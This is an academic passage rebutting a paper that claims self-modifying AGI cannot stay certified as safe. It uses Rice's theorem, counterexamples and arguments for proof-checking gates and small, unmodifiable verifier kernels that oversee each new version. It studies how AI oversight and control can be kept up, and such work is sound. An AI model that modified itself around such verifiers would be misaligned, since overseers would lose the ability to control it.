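Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can remain certified as safe. The paper represents self-modification as a computable function Φ, which takes a program x and returns its next version, Φ(x). It then asks for which programs the safety status stays the same:

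x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe.

When three conditions hold, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x keeps its safety status. Φ must depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. Φ must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never produces any output must be unsafe both before and after the change. "Keeps its safety status" is then a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

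That proof is correct, but it is about deciding the question for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that certification can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. That does not follow, and a simple example contradicts it. Suppose each modification raises all of a program's outputs by 1, and a program is safe if it always produces a number and that number is never 10. This meets the theorem's conditions, because a program that always outputs 9 is safe now but won't be after the next modification. But a program that always outputs 11 will output 12 after one modification, then 13, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it stays safe, because its output starts above 10 and only rises.

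The paper also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next modification. Its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so for a program known to be safe the answer is always "no". The general question is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can decide which programs are safe before the modification.

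A gate also has an easier task than predicting the effects of Φ, because it receives the text of each new version before anyone runs it and can reject any version that it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted kinds of modification can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a system could halt after each change until a verifier has certified the new version, but objects that the system would be unavailable in the meantime. However, the old version can keep working while the checker examines the new one, so the only drawback is that improvements arrive later.

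Another theorem in the paper shows that every new version can pass a finite set of tests and still behave badly on other inputs. Like Agarwal's argument about finite queries, it limits what testing can establish but doesn't limit static analysis.

A checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system that writes the proofs. Milawa's kernel can check gigabytes of proof with 1,700 lines of code, and nothing requires those lines to change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a general AI could adequately supervise another general AI, and that each supervisor would modify itself too and so need its own supervisor, without end. But the series can end with a small program that people have examined and the agent can't modify.

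Some of the pessimism is justified, because an agent may reach a point where it can't prove any remaining improvement safe. The theorem doesn't show how soon that would happen, or how much the agent could improve first.
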